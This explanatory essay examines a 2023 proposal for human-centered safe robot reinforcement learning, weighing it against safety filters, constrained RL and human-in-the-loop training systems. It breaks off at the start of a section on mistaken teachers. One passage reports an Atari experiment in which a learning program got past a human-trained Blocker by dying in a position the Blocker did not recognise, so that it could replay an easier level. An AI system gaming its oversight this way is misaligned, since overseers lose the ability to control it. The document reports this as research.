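# The human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework of Gu, Knoll and co-authors (2023)

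## What the paper proposes and why

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Roboticists use RL to teach robots to walk and to grasp objects. Safe robot RL aims to keep the robot, and anyone near it, from harm while it learns and afterward. In *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) propose organizing this work around the people who share the robot's space. They divide the robot's learning into three stages and argue that in each stage information should pass in both directions between human and robot.

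The article appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Neurorobotics* on 9 November 2023, after a first preprint on 25 February. The journal labels it a "Perspective". It consists of a review of earlier methods, a diagram, the three stages and a list of open problems. It contains no algorithm, formula or experiment, so its claims rest on its reasoning and on other people's experiments.

The six authors are Shangding Gu and Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich, Alap Kshirsagar and Jan Peters of the Technical University of Darmstadt, Yali Du of King's College London, and Guang Chen of Tongji University. The contribution statement lists them by initials, and two of them are AK. The entries follow the order of the author list, so the last one must be Knoll's. It is the only entry that includes conceptualization, and it also covers funding, resources, project administration, supervision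 and editing. The earlier AK is Kshirsagar, who worked on the methodology and the first draft, as did Gu and Du.

### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a robot arm is learning to hand a mug to a person in a kitchen. At any moment the arm is in a state that includes the positions of its joints, the mug and the person's hand. It picks an action, such as moving the gripper two centimeters forward. The designer has written a reward, perhaps one point when the person takes the mug and a deduction for a spill. The policy is the learned rule that picks the action in each state. Early in training it is close to random, so the arm drops mugs or pushes them too far. Over many attempts, the rewards shift the policy toward movements that end with the mug in the person's hand.

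*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), the study on which the framework's central argument relies, models this setting as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form. The process has five parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A model-based method estimates *T*, so the arm can predict what a fast push toward the person's face would do without making it. Model-free RL makes no such prediction and adjusts the policy using the results of actions the arm has already tried. This procedure distinguishes an injury from a spill only by the size of the reward deduction, which comes after the event.

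### Robots, humans and their environment

The paper's diagram connects robots, humans and the environment through two inner loops and an outer one. In one inner loop, the robot acts on the environment and receives rewards or other information back, as in ordinary RL. In the other, the human does the same. The outer loop carries signals directly between robot and human, in both directions. Gu and colleagues use the term "interactive behaviors" for behaviors through which the two influence each other. In their example, a robot crossing a public space plans a path around the pedestrians and signals to them to move aside, while the pedestrians plan their own paths around the robot and signal to it.

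The example clearly illustrates mutual influence but has little to do with learning, since a robot with a fixed program could do everything the robot does in it. It also shows how broadly the authors use the word "feedback", which they define as any type of information transfer between two elements. This definition covers a shout, a reward, a turn signal and a spoken explanation.

The authors use this diagram to identify a gap in earlier research. They write that most conventional methods for safe robot RL involve no human interaction, and that methods with a human teacher pass information only from teacher to robot. The second claim is too strong, and the authors later soften it, writing that "most" such methods lack feedback from the robot and citing work in which a robot showed its uncertainty through non-verbal cues. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019), which they also cite, is a clearer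 exception. Its learning program pauses in unfamiliar surroundings and asks its human trainer which of two actions to take. Such a question counts as feedback by Gu and co-authors' definition. Robots that explained their decisions to a teacher, or told a human partner how well the partner was doing, were still scarce in 2023.

### The three stages

The first stage is safe exploration, in which a robot that enters a new environment has to gather information about it without harming itself, the people there or anything else. The human can block or replace a dangerous action, and the robot can ask the human questions and explain its behavior. The human can also question the robot to find out what it has learned about its surroundings.

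In the safety value alignment stage, the robot learns what the people around it intend and what they consider safe. Some unsafe events can be identified without human judgment. A sensor can detect that a car has bumped another car or that an arm has broken, and the designer can attach a penalty to the event. Other cases depend on what people find acceptable. For example, the authors ask whether an autonomous vehicle should cut in line to reach its goal sooner, which might be wrong even if it causes no collision. Two-way feedback is meant to let the robot infer people's values from their responses and explain to them how it reached its decisions. The one experiment the authors cite for such an exchange, by Luyao Yuan and co-workers in 2022, used a simple navigation task.

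In safe collaboration, the last stage, the robot works with people toward shared goals without harming them. Typical tasks are assembling a product together, carrying an object, or passing things from hand to hand. Gu and colleagues devote most of this part to the weaknesses of existing work. Researchers tried their controllers in simplified scenarios or did not test them with people outside the training group, and programs that had practiced only with copies of themselves coordinated poorly with human partners. Gu and colleagues write much less about two-way feedback. They suggest that "evaluative feedback" from robot to human could help, but don't describe what it would contain or how a worker might use it.

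### Infants and chatbots

The authors explain much of their proposal through two comparisons to children. In the caption to the figure of the three stages, they describe a newborn who first learns to walk with its parents' help, then learns human values from teachers, and finally creates new things with collaborators. Elsewhere they compare the robot during exploration to an infant whose parents safeguard it.

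Parents keep small children alive while the children explore, but research on infants suggests that parents' messages are only part of the reason. In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) placed 30 infants at the edge of a platform with an adjustable drop, while their mothers either encouraged them to come down or told them not to. Ten of the infants were one-year-olds who had been walking for about six weeks. At a drop six centimeters beyond what each could manage, these novices tried to walk over the edge on 64 percent of trials when their mothers discouraged them and 55 percent when their mothers encouraged them. Discouragement did have an effect at 90 centimeters, but the novices still stepped off on 30 percent of trials and an experimenter caught them. Infants with more experience refused the dangerous drops whatever their mothers said, and took advice mainly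 where the risk was unclear.

The sample of ten novices was small, though the same laboratory had seen similar recklessness in earlier studies. The least experienced learners, who most needed advice, used it least consistently, which complicates the analogy. A person's hands kept them safe, which corresponds to human intervention, and conversation contributed little. Karasik and colleagues suggest that the novices did not recognize that they didn't know what to do. A robot that asks for help only when it detects its own uncertainty could fail in the same way.

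Mistakes also have different consequences for infants and robots. Infants often fall while learning to walk, and the falls seem to carry only a negligible penalty (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2023, *Walking and falling*). An infant can therefore learn from thousands of errors, whereas a single error by a heavy robot arm may injure the person beside it.

The other comparison is with ChatGPT, which the authors call a "conversational robot". In their account, people's judgments of the system's output are used to build a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. They say that training against this model brings the system closer to human values, and that the system then gives "safe feedback" to its users. The human feedback fits the framework well. ChatGPT's "feedback" fits less well because it is simply the trained system's answers, while the robot's messages in the framework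 are supposed to help a teacher during training by showing what the robot has learned and where it may go wrong. Harm can also happen earlier with a robot, because a bad movement has already taken place by the time someone rates it, while a person rating a bad answer can reject it before any user acts on it.

### The argument

The authors do not set out their case as a list of premises, but the passage on safe exploration contains one:

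1. A robot that learns by model-free RL cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one.
2. People already know many of the actions that would do harm, and can pass this knowledge to the robot.
3. Constant human supervision takes too much labor in complex real-world tasks.
4. Two-way feedback reduces that labor.

Gu and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues for the claim about model-free RL but leave out the original sentence's opening condition, "Without prior knowledge". A robot can be given such knowledge in several ways, such as practicing in simulation or starting from a policy that imitates human demonstrations. Saunders and colleagues find neither of these sufficient, since nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks and further training can undo what the robot learned by imitation. These are practical limits, so the general claim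 is weaker than it looks in the 2023 paper. In the paragraph after the claim, Gu and colleagues also describe a counterexample, a method that can guarantee safe exploration with model-free RL if the engineers have an accurate model of the robot or a perfect tracking controller. Methods of this kind, including safety filters that check each action against a model, are the main rival to the framework.

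For exploration, Gu, Knoll and co-authors assume that people know the dangers, which is reasonable in a kitchen. Frye and Feige make the same assumption openly and restrict their method to settings where it holds. Yet in the passage on value alignment, Gu and co-authors observe that current algorithms "assume that humans understand the dangers", and they later warn that people may give the robot wrong safety signals by mistake or on purpose. They do not go back to consider how much of this error their argument can tolerate.

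Gu, Knoll and co-authors cite no source where they call the labor "prohibitive", but a work they had just cited supports the claim. In it, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to oversee a program learning one of the harder Atari games. According to *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), robot systems that learn with human help still generally leave it to the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction.

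The proposal then depends on whether two-way feedback reduces the time people must spend, but the paper gives neither a citation nor an estimate for this. Gu, Knoll and co-authors write that it "can reduce the human-time cost" and name three channels: the robot asks the human, the robot explains itself, and the human asks the robot. Only the robot's questions obviously save time, since the person can look away between them. Following explanations and questioning the robot both take time. They may save time overall if they help the person correct the robot sooner or trust it in familiar situations, but someone would have to measure that.

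Some evidence for letting the robot ask questions existed before 2023. In the program by Frye and Feige, the learner counts how many times, *f*, it has already asked for guidance in the same immediate surroundings. It asks again with probability *p* raised to the power *f*, where *p* is a setting between 0 and 1. In surroundings where it has never asked, *f* is 0 and the probability is 1, so it always asks. The trainer then chooses between two candidate actions or rejects both. The researchers tested the program on a small grid with water in it and trained each version 1,000 times. An ordinary RL program fell into the water about 2,300 times on average before it found the best route. With *p* at 0.99, the average was 0.6 falls, with about 49 questions asked.

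That is a large effect from very few questions, although the "parent" was another program that always answered correctly, and a grid has far fewer kinds of unfamiliar surroundings than a home. Saunders and colleagues had also listed selective questions as a way to save labor, but only if the system blocks the action itself or makes sure that a person is watching whenever a new kind of catastrophe is possible, since a single missed case defeats the purpose. Neither study tested explanations, or questions from the human to the robot, which are the parts of the proposal that go furthest beyond earlier work.

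### How much the authors claim

Gu and colleagues present human interaction as helpful for safe robot RL, not as a requirement. They write that interactive behaviors "can help" with each stage, "can lead to better" safe robot RL, and deserve more attention from researchers. Saunders and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2017. They wrote that for model-free RL, a human ready to intervene was "currently the only way to prevent all catastrophes", although their discussion allowed for an automated overseer of equal reliability.

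A single robot that learned safely among people with no human help would refute the strong claim but not the modest one, that communication can help. Almost no result could refute the modest claim, given how broadly the authors define feedback. The useful claim lies between the two. It is that a robot that asks questions and gives explanations needs less human time than one that only receives corrections, and does no more harm. An experiment could settle this for a given task by comparing both arrangements with the same robot and the same kind of supervisor.

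### The order of the stages

Gu, Knoll and co-authors present the stages as a sequence in which the robot explores, "then" learns what people value, and "finally" collaborates with them. But a robot cannot explore safely without some standard of harm, and much of that standard comes from people. Saunders and colleagues, for example, define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, so the overseer's values affect exploration from the beginning. In Frye and Feige's program, the trainer's preferences likewise guide exploration and train the policy at the same time.

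The three stages of exploration, alignment and collaboration make better sense as tasks that run side by side, though the sequence is partly defensible. Exploration could begin with only a rough idea of harm, which alignment would then refine. The kitchen arm could start with a few fixed limits on speed and on force near a person, and later learn finer distinctions, for instance that this person does not want hot drinks passed over a child's head. But the arm may pass a hot drink over the child's head while it is still exploring. It would also have to explore again whenever it moved to another kitchen, long after it had started to collaborate.

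Near the end of the paper, Gu and colleagues name four open challenges: robustness to people who give wrong or malicious signals, efficient use of scarce human data, transparency of the robot's decisions to the people around it, and adaptability to unstable, uncertain or unknown environments. To improve adaptability, they recommend bringing human knowledge and value alignment into exploration. They added this recommendation after the preprint, which pointed only to game theory and cognitive science there. They argue that exploration with interactive behaviors may take a long time and that human input would make the robot more adaptable. They stop short of saying that safe exploration depends on human input from the start, and the published figure still shows the three stages in their original order.

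## Can robots learn safely without a person in the loop?

The main alternative to human help is to build safety into the learning method or the controller, and the case for it is strong. A person gets tired and needs time to react, while a safety filter can check every command. One filter that engineers recently tested beside people runs about 167 times a second. A filter can also reject an action the robot has never tried, because it calculates the result from a model. Where this works, a robot using model-free RL does not have to cause an accident before it learns to avoid one.

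### Limits on average cost

Most research on safe RL settles for less than this, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It lets the robot learn about safety from experience, often through constrained RL, in which the robot receives a cost as well as a reward:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c the cost, γ the discount factor and d a limit that the designer sets. E stands for the average over many runs, and a limit on an average does not rule out a single accident. Suppose the kitchen arm incurs a cost of 1 when it hits someone and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.001 per handover. Leaving discounting aside, an arm that hits someone once in every 1,000 handovers meets the limit. At 20 handovers a day, it would hit someone about every seven weeks. A limit of zero would rule out collisions in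 theory, but the robot estimates its average cost from trials, and no finite number of collision-free trials can prove that the true average is zero.

The limit also describes the policy that training is supposed to produce. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* that such methods often violate their limits during training, which makes them unsuitable for training on a real robot. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) narrow this gap in *ProSh* by adding a filter that also operates during training. But the filter relies on a learned estimate of future cost and keeps actions safe only "in expectation", so a single accident remains possible.

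### Checking every action

Provably safe RL requires the robot to stay safe at every moment of training and use, instead of only limiting an average. The designer writes a function k(s) that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in states the robot must never enter. Before the robot acts, a program uses a model to calculate all the states that the action could lead to. In the definition by Krasowski and colleagues, the action is allowed only if all of those states are safe and each leaves the robot a safe next action. A robot that starts in a safe state can then always continue safely. If the model covers everything the real robot and its surroundings can do, the check never allows a harmful action, though it may reject harmless ones.

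Gu and colleagues list three methods of this kind, which differ in how they handle an unsafe action. In an invented example, a wheeled robot is 0.5 m from a person standing still. It can brake at a = 1 m/s², so it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v. Ignoring reaction time, its highest safe speed is √(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1.0 m/s. The policy commands 1.4 m/s, and the robot would need 0.98 m to stop from that speed.

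| Method | What happens to the command | Speed of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The policy can choose only among safe speeds | 0.7 m/s, if the program rescales the command |
| Replacement | The filter discards the command and substitutes a safe one | 0 m/s, or a random speed up to 1.0 m/s |
| Projection | The filter picks the safe speed closest to the command | 1.0 m/s |

The masking figure follows a formula by Krasowski and colleagues that scales the full range of commands down to the safe range. If the policy can command anything from −2 to 2 m/s and the safe range is −1 to 1 m/s, an output of 1.4 becomes 0.7. Because the formula requires both ranges to have the same midpoint, it also halves the robot's top speed for backing away from the person, which is needlessly strict.

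The choice of method affects what the robot practices. Projection turns every excessive command into exactly 1.0 m/s, so the robot spends much of its training at the edge of what is safe. If the method replaces those commands with a stop, the robot practices stopping. Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All of them kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best results on average across five RL algorithms. These are small tasks, and only a few of the 47 earlier studies in their survey included physical experiments. They also mention that the replacement action could come from a person, which makes human intervention closely related to these methods.

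### ATACOM

Gu and colleagues consider the method ATACOM ("Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold") safe for model-free RL, given an accurate robot model or a perfect tracking controller (the program that makes the motors follow the commanded movement). Puze Liu and co-workers introduced it in 2022 in *Robot reinforcement learning on the constraint manifold*. Jan Peters co-authored both that paper and the human-centered framework.

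ATACOM restricts the policy to movements that satisfy the constraint, rather than correcting a bad command afterward. In the braking example, the designer could set k to the stopping distance minus the distance to the person. The method adds a variable μ for the remaining room, so that k(s) + μ = 0. At 0.6 m/s the robot needs 0.18 m to stop, which leaves μ = 0.32 m. The combinations of state and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. At each point, ATACOM uses the robot model to calculate which movements run along this surface, and the policy's output selects only among them. As μ approaches zero, the method scales down any movement that would use up the remaining room. An output of 1.4 would therefore speed the robot up only as far as the distance to the person allows. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (July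 2026) presents a variant that leaves commands unchanged when the robot is moving away from a limit.

Liu and colleagues showed that a physical robot can learn this way. They trained an arm in simulation to play air hockey, and it scored on 87 percent of its shots there. It scored on only 12 percent on a real table, because the real arm and puck moved differently from the simulated ones. The arm then practiced on the real table for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. Its success rate rose to 71 percent, compared with 30 percent for a conventional planning program, and violations of the safety limits stayed close to zero during the evaluations. The limits protected the arm and the table, as the task involved no people.

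Liu and colleagues also tested how much the model's accuracy matters by giving ATACOM incorrect top speeds for the simulated arm. With the correct speed, the arm broke a limit in 0.1 percent of training episodes, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and followed its commands imperfectly. Violations increased when the model overstated the arm's speed, since ATACOM then relied on movements the arm could not carry out. Understating the speed generally led to fewer violations but weaker play. The model therefore does not have to be perfect, but underestimating the arm's speed is safer than overestimating it.

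### When the model is wrong

The braking example shows how bad the second kind of error can be. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can only brake at 0.5 m/s². The filter still allows 1.0 m/s, but the robot needs 1.0 m to stop from that speed. It reaches the person after 0.5 m, still moving at about 0.7 m/s. The proof is correct, but only for a robot with better brakes. The masked command of 0.7 m/s would stop the robot one centimeter short of the person, but only by luck, because the mask would also have allowed 1.0 m/s.

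Engineers can protect against this by assuming the weaker brakes from the start, which lowers the speed limit to about 0.7 m/s on both wet and dry floors. But they have to know how weak the brakes can get. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that provably safe RL does not apply without a model that covers the real conditions.

Gu and colleagues call this problem adaptability and distinguish four types of environment. In a trusted environment, the robot has the information it needs and nothing changes, such as when it grasps an object in a static scene. An unstable environment changes, but information about it is available. In an uncertain environment the information is incomplete, and in an unknown environment there is none. They consider safety achievable in trusted environments but difficult in the other three.

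This classification gives a fair idea of what a safety filter can handle. In an unstable environment, the filter needs a limit on how fast things can change and good measurements of those changes. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a target among ten obstacles circling at up to the robot's own top speed. When ATACOM received the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot arrived without a collision in 90 percent of runs. This fell to 64 percent when ATACOM estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and to 34 percent when it treated the obstacles as stationary. More accurate sensors would not have prevented some of the collisions, because obstacles closed in from several sides and left the robot no safe movement.

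Researchers have begun to learn models of uncertain environments along with each model's margin of error. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write that existing filters usually assume knowledge that engineers seldom have. Their filter uses samples to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state, and guards against the worst case within the margin of error. This gives a guarantee with high confidence, but someone has to collect the samples first. *X-Safe* (2026) uses masking to give robot arms probabilistic guarantees against collisions, but only in nearly static surroundings.

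In an unknown environment, the filter lacks the information it needs for its calculations. Learning without a guarantee does not solve the problem either, since learned obstacle avoidance still adapts poorly to unfamiliar indoor spaces with moving obstacles, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance of Mobile Robots* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The case for human help is strongest in these environments because a person may already know them. For example, someone whose kitchen is new to the robot can see that the floor is wet and tell it.

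### Robots that work near people

The most advanced physical tests near people use a filter called SARA shield. In each control cycle, it calculates the path the robot would follow if it took its next step and then braked to a halt, and everywhere the person could reach in that time, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 m/s. Earlier versions stopped the robot before the two regions could overlap. The version in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) permits contact if the robot's kinetic energy stays below thresholds for pain and injury, with stricter thresholds where the robot could trap a hand against the table.

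In their physical test, a person did tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws within reach of a moving arm. With the new shield, the arm covered 93.7 percent of the distance it would have covered without a shield, compared with 55.9 percent for the version that avoids all contact. The researchers also had the arm press against a force-measuring device, five times for each of 20 combinations of tool shape and body part, and no reading exceeded its limit. The guarantee assumes that the system can track the person's body within a known error and that the person does not actively push into the robot in a harmful way.

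This version of the shield depended on a motion-tracking system. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replaced it with cameras and a program that predicts where each joint of the body will be. They put the probability of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in a million hours. That is just below the limit for the safety level collaborative robots usually have to meet, which also sets requirements for the hardware. They obtained the figure by placing recorded human movements at random positions around a simulated robot. They first removed all movements faster than 2 m/s, so the figure does not cover fast movements such as a lunge. In every test on a physical arm, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but they do not report how many tests they ran.

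Neither of the arms that worked near people was learning. The arm in the first study repeated a fixed pick-and-place movement, and the second study tested the prediction of human motion, not a learned policy for the robot. The shield can work with RL, and *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) combines the two in simulation. In the physical experiments, only the air hockey arm learned, and it did so with nobody near it.

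A deeper reason why nobody has joined the two may be that people adapt to the robot. Yu (2026), in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, reports that safety filters are already in use but that learned policies with proven stability are not, and attributes the difficulty to this adaptation. The robot's movement changes what the person does next, so recordings of earlier behavior stop being representative, and statistical guarantees based on them are no longer justified. Gu and colleagues put this mutual influence at the center of their framework, and it supports their concern better than their own pedestrian example.

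### Who decides what counts as harm

Gu and colleagues respond to the rival view with an argument about values. Sensors can detect a collision, but the car in their example could cut into a line while keeping a safe distance from every other vehicle, and a filter that checks only distances would allow the maneuver. People have to judge whether it is acceptable.

This point holds even for collisions. SARA shield raised the arm's output from 56 to 94 percent largely because its designers changed the rule from "no contact" to "no painful contact". In doing so, they decided what people should have to put up with, based on industrial standards and injury studies.

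But people can make such decisions before training starts. A programmer could write a rule against cutting in, and the car could then learn with nobody watching. The example shows that people must set the standard. To show that they must also take part in the learning, Gu and co-authors would need cases that nobody can write down in advance, such as when a driver has left a gap on purpose to let the car in. Such cases are common, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that human feedback is an unreliable way to teach safety limits, particularly limits that depend on circumstances or rarely apply.

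Gu, Knoll and their co-authors do not treat learning with a person in the loop and learning without one as mutually exclusive. Gu, Du and Knoll also published work in 2023 on safe RL for groups of robots, using constraints and no human in the loop. The framework paper recommends the two algorithms from that work, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimization and Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization Lagrangian, as a possible direction for unstable environments. Both are constrained RL methods, so the weakness of average limits applies to them too.

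A filter that checks every action would be a better complement to human feedback. The filter would prevent violent contact, and people would teach the robot the rest, much as the training system HIL-SERL combines human corrections with a protective low-level controller. Wrong feedback could make the robot slow or rude, but the filter would keep it from breaking someone's wrist, provided the filter's model of the robot's brakes is right.

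## Can people supervise robot learning at a bearable cost?

People have to spend time teaching a robot what its safety filter doesn't cover, and the best estimates of how much time come from a 2017 experiment with Atari games. Since then, the time a person needs to train a robot arm on one task has fallen to a few hours, and in 2026 several groups began to hand most of that work to machines. But nearly all of these savings are in the time people spend helping a robot that is stuck. Researchers know much less about how much time people need to spend keeping a dangerous robot from hurting someone.

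### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues had a person check each action a learning program proposed before it reached the game. The game ran slowly, and the person saw the screen at each step. If the action was catastrophic, the person sent a harmless one to the game instead, and the program received a penalty. After 4.5 hours the person stopped, and the researchers trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then checked the program's actions for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at normal speed.

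Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers invented one for each game. In Pong the paddle must not come near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner the player must not lose a life on the first level. Without supervision, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervision prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, or from 5,000 to about 100 deaths per million frames. That is a large improvement, but 100 deaths are still far too many if each stands for an injured person.

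The researchers also tried giving the program the penalty without blocking the action. This version never stopped causing catastrophes, and in Pong they traced the problem to forgetting. Once a program avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer receives the penalty, and further training can undo what it learned. Even after a program had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. A robot that continues to learn therefore needs a safeguard that stays on, such as a Blocker or a safety filter.

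The first Blocker for Road Runner failed. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, where the program scored more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to move along the top of the screen to a corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it, in a position the Blocker presumably did not recognize. The death rate rose almost to its unsupervised level. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

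### Why safer robots cost more to supervise

Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time C with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person judges for each catastrophic one. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is about 4.4 hours.

The ratio was this low because an untrained program constantly makes mistakes. Once the program learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with such a program, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of nonstop watching, or more than a year of full-time work. They similarly estimated that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would take at least a year, because a program might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge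 it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them all would take a person two and a half years without a break.

This is awkward for home robots because teaching a Blocker takes more human time as the robot gets safer. A kitchen arm that endangers someone once in 100,000 movements gives its teacher very few dangerous examples to label. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for catastrophes, possibly in simulation, to lower ρ. That is easy with ledges in a game but harder with people, whose behavior is difficult to simulate.

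### From years to hours

Saunders and colleagues also suggested building programs that learn from less data, and there has been much progress on this since. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a system called HIL-SERL to train physical robot arms to insert a computer's memory module, assemble a shelf and fit a car dashboard, among other tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, but fitting a timing belt took six. Learning to insert the memory module took 32,000 steps of practice, compared with the 100 million frames in the Montezuma's Revenge estimate.

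The operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations for a typical task. Then the robot practices while the operator watches with a 3D mouse at hand. When the arm gets stuck or is heading for a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over, and the system stores the corrective movements with the demonstrations. Half of the data in each training update comes from this store. The takeovers are long at first, get shorter as the policy improves, and eventually stop.

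The trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Policies that imitated people, in most cases using the same number of demonstrations and corrections, succeeded in 49.7 percent of trials on average and took 1.8 times as long. Without live corrections, even policies trained with 200 demonstrations succeeded in only 48 percent of trials for the memory module and none for the dashboard, but the policy for flipping an object in a pan succeeded in 100 percent.

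None of these figures shows that the operator prevented harm. Luo and colleagues counted successes, seconds per task and takeovers, but not injuries, collisions or broken parts, though they mention that the computer still booted after the robot assembled it.

The hardware also had protection that did not depend on the operator. For most tasks, the policy sets a target position ten times a second, and a low-level controller pulls the arm toward it like a spring, updating the force 1,000 times a second. A spring pulls harder the farther it stretches, so a distant target could slam the arm into the table. Luo and colleagues therefore limit the distance the controller takes into account, which also limits the force. For example, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter and a limit of one centimeter, the spring would never pull with more than 10 newtons. The limit works like a crude safety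 filter. Luo and colleagues did not compare the number of accidents with the limit alone to the number with both the limit and an operator, so their results don't show how much the operator adds to safety.

A factory that needs a few skills can spare two hours of an operator's time for each. But HIL-SERL learns each task from scratch, so 50 household chores at two hours each would take 100 hours of a skilled operator's time. Luo and colleagues did not test the system in unstructured environments such as homes, where the robot would probably need more practice for each chore.

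### Handing supervision to machines

Much of what an operator does may not require a person. In June 2026, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argued that most of the human cost comes from robots that are in no danger but are getting nowhere. Their system estimates how close the task is to completion, as a value V between 0 and 1, and calculates a risk score:

R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

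ΔVᵢ is the change in V i steps ago, ε is the progress the designers expect per step, and γ gives recent steps more weight. When V stops rising, the shortfalls add up and R grows. If R passes a threshold, the system takes control. It searches its records of past rescues for a similar situation and steers the arm toward a state that led to a good outcome before.

On five tasks with a physical arm, a person controlled 14.6 percent of the training steps, 57 percent less than the 34.3 percent under HIL-SERL. The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 percent. Deng and colleagues report the relative gain, 8.6 percent. With 20 test episodes per task, the difference is seven more successes in 100 attempts, which could be chance.

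The score measures stalled progress, which is a poor indicator of danger. If a kitchen arm quickly swings a full mug past someone's face while handing it to them, V rises throughout the motion and R stays low, unless the training records count such handovers as failures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

A month later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, presented AutoSERL, which replaces the live operator with a single recorded demonstration. If the gripper strays more than two centimeters from the relevant part of the recorded path, the program guides it back, unless that would mean going backward. If the arm stalls near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the recording. AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts on each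 of the six tasks, and on five of them it needed no more training time than HIL-SERL. Hanging a spoon on a hook took 35 minutes of training instead of 70. People still had to mark which attempts had succeeded. The recorded path avoids only the obstacles that the demonstrator avoided, so it does not protect someone who later puts a hand in the way.

*UniIntervene++*, the October 2026 successor to UniIntervene, compared all four systems on five tasks, with 60 test episodes per task:

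| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54% |
| AutoSERL | 74% | 14% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

The new system learns to choose between three controllers: the robot's own policy, a program that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program of movements. From time to time it runs the policy unaided to measure how much the policy has improved. A human can still take over for safety, but this is not one of the options the system chooses from.

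The drop to 0.8 percent is impressive, but the figure covers only the time a person spends steering the robot, not the time spent watching it. On the slowest task, moving a ring, training took 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.3 percent of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds. Takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states, and someone had to be watching to catch them. The labor argument of Gu, Knoll and co-authors is about this watching. The percentage also leaves out the work of preparing the program of movements. Without that program, the robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks used to test the program's contribution.

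The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. UniIntervene had previously beaten HIL-SERL's success rate but this time only equaled it. AutoSERL, which had matched HIL-SERL in its own study, fell well behind. In one attempt its gripper missed the ring, and the arm continued along the recorded path without it. HIL-SERL's results varied too. For wiping a whiteboard, the same laboratory reported in June that humans controlled 30.5 percent of the steps, and in October that they controlled 63.1 percent. The setup may have changed, but operators also decide for themselves when to intervene, so any comparison depends partly on the operator.

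*Mutual Enhancement of Large Language and Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024), by Gu, a co-author of the human-centered framework, cites the framework for its two-way feedback but uses a language model as the teacher. The language model gives the RL program a hint. The program acts on the hint, estimates whether it did better than before, and sends the model positive or negative feedback. In a simulated task where the program had to reach a red ball, it performed better and learned faster with this feedback to the language model than without it.

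The 2023 paper only asserted that feedback from the learner can improve the teaching, and this result supports that idea. But the result comes from one simple task in which nothing could be broken, and Gu measured performance, not safety. The language model was also very small, with 80 million parameters. A larger model would contain more information about kitchens, but someone would still have to check that what it treats as dangerous matches what the people in the room consider dangerous.

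### When the teacher is wrong

Gu, Knoll and co-authors warn about mistaken and malicious signals, but people may also sincerely disagree about what is safe. Recent experiments mostly address mistakes and suggest that they are common.

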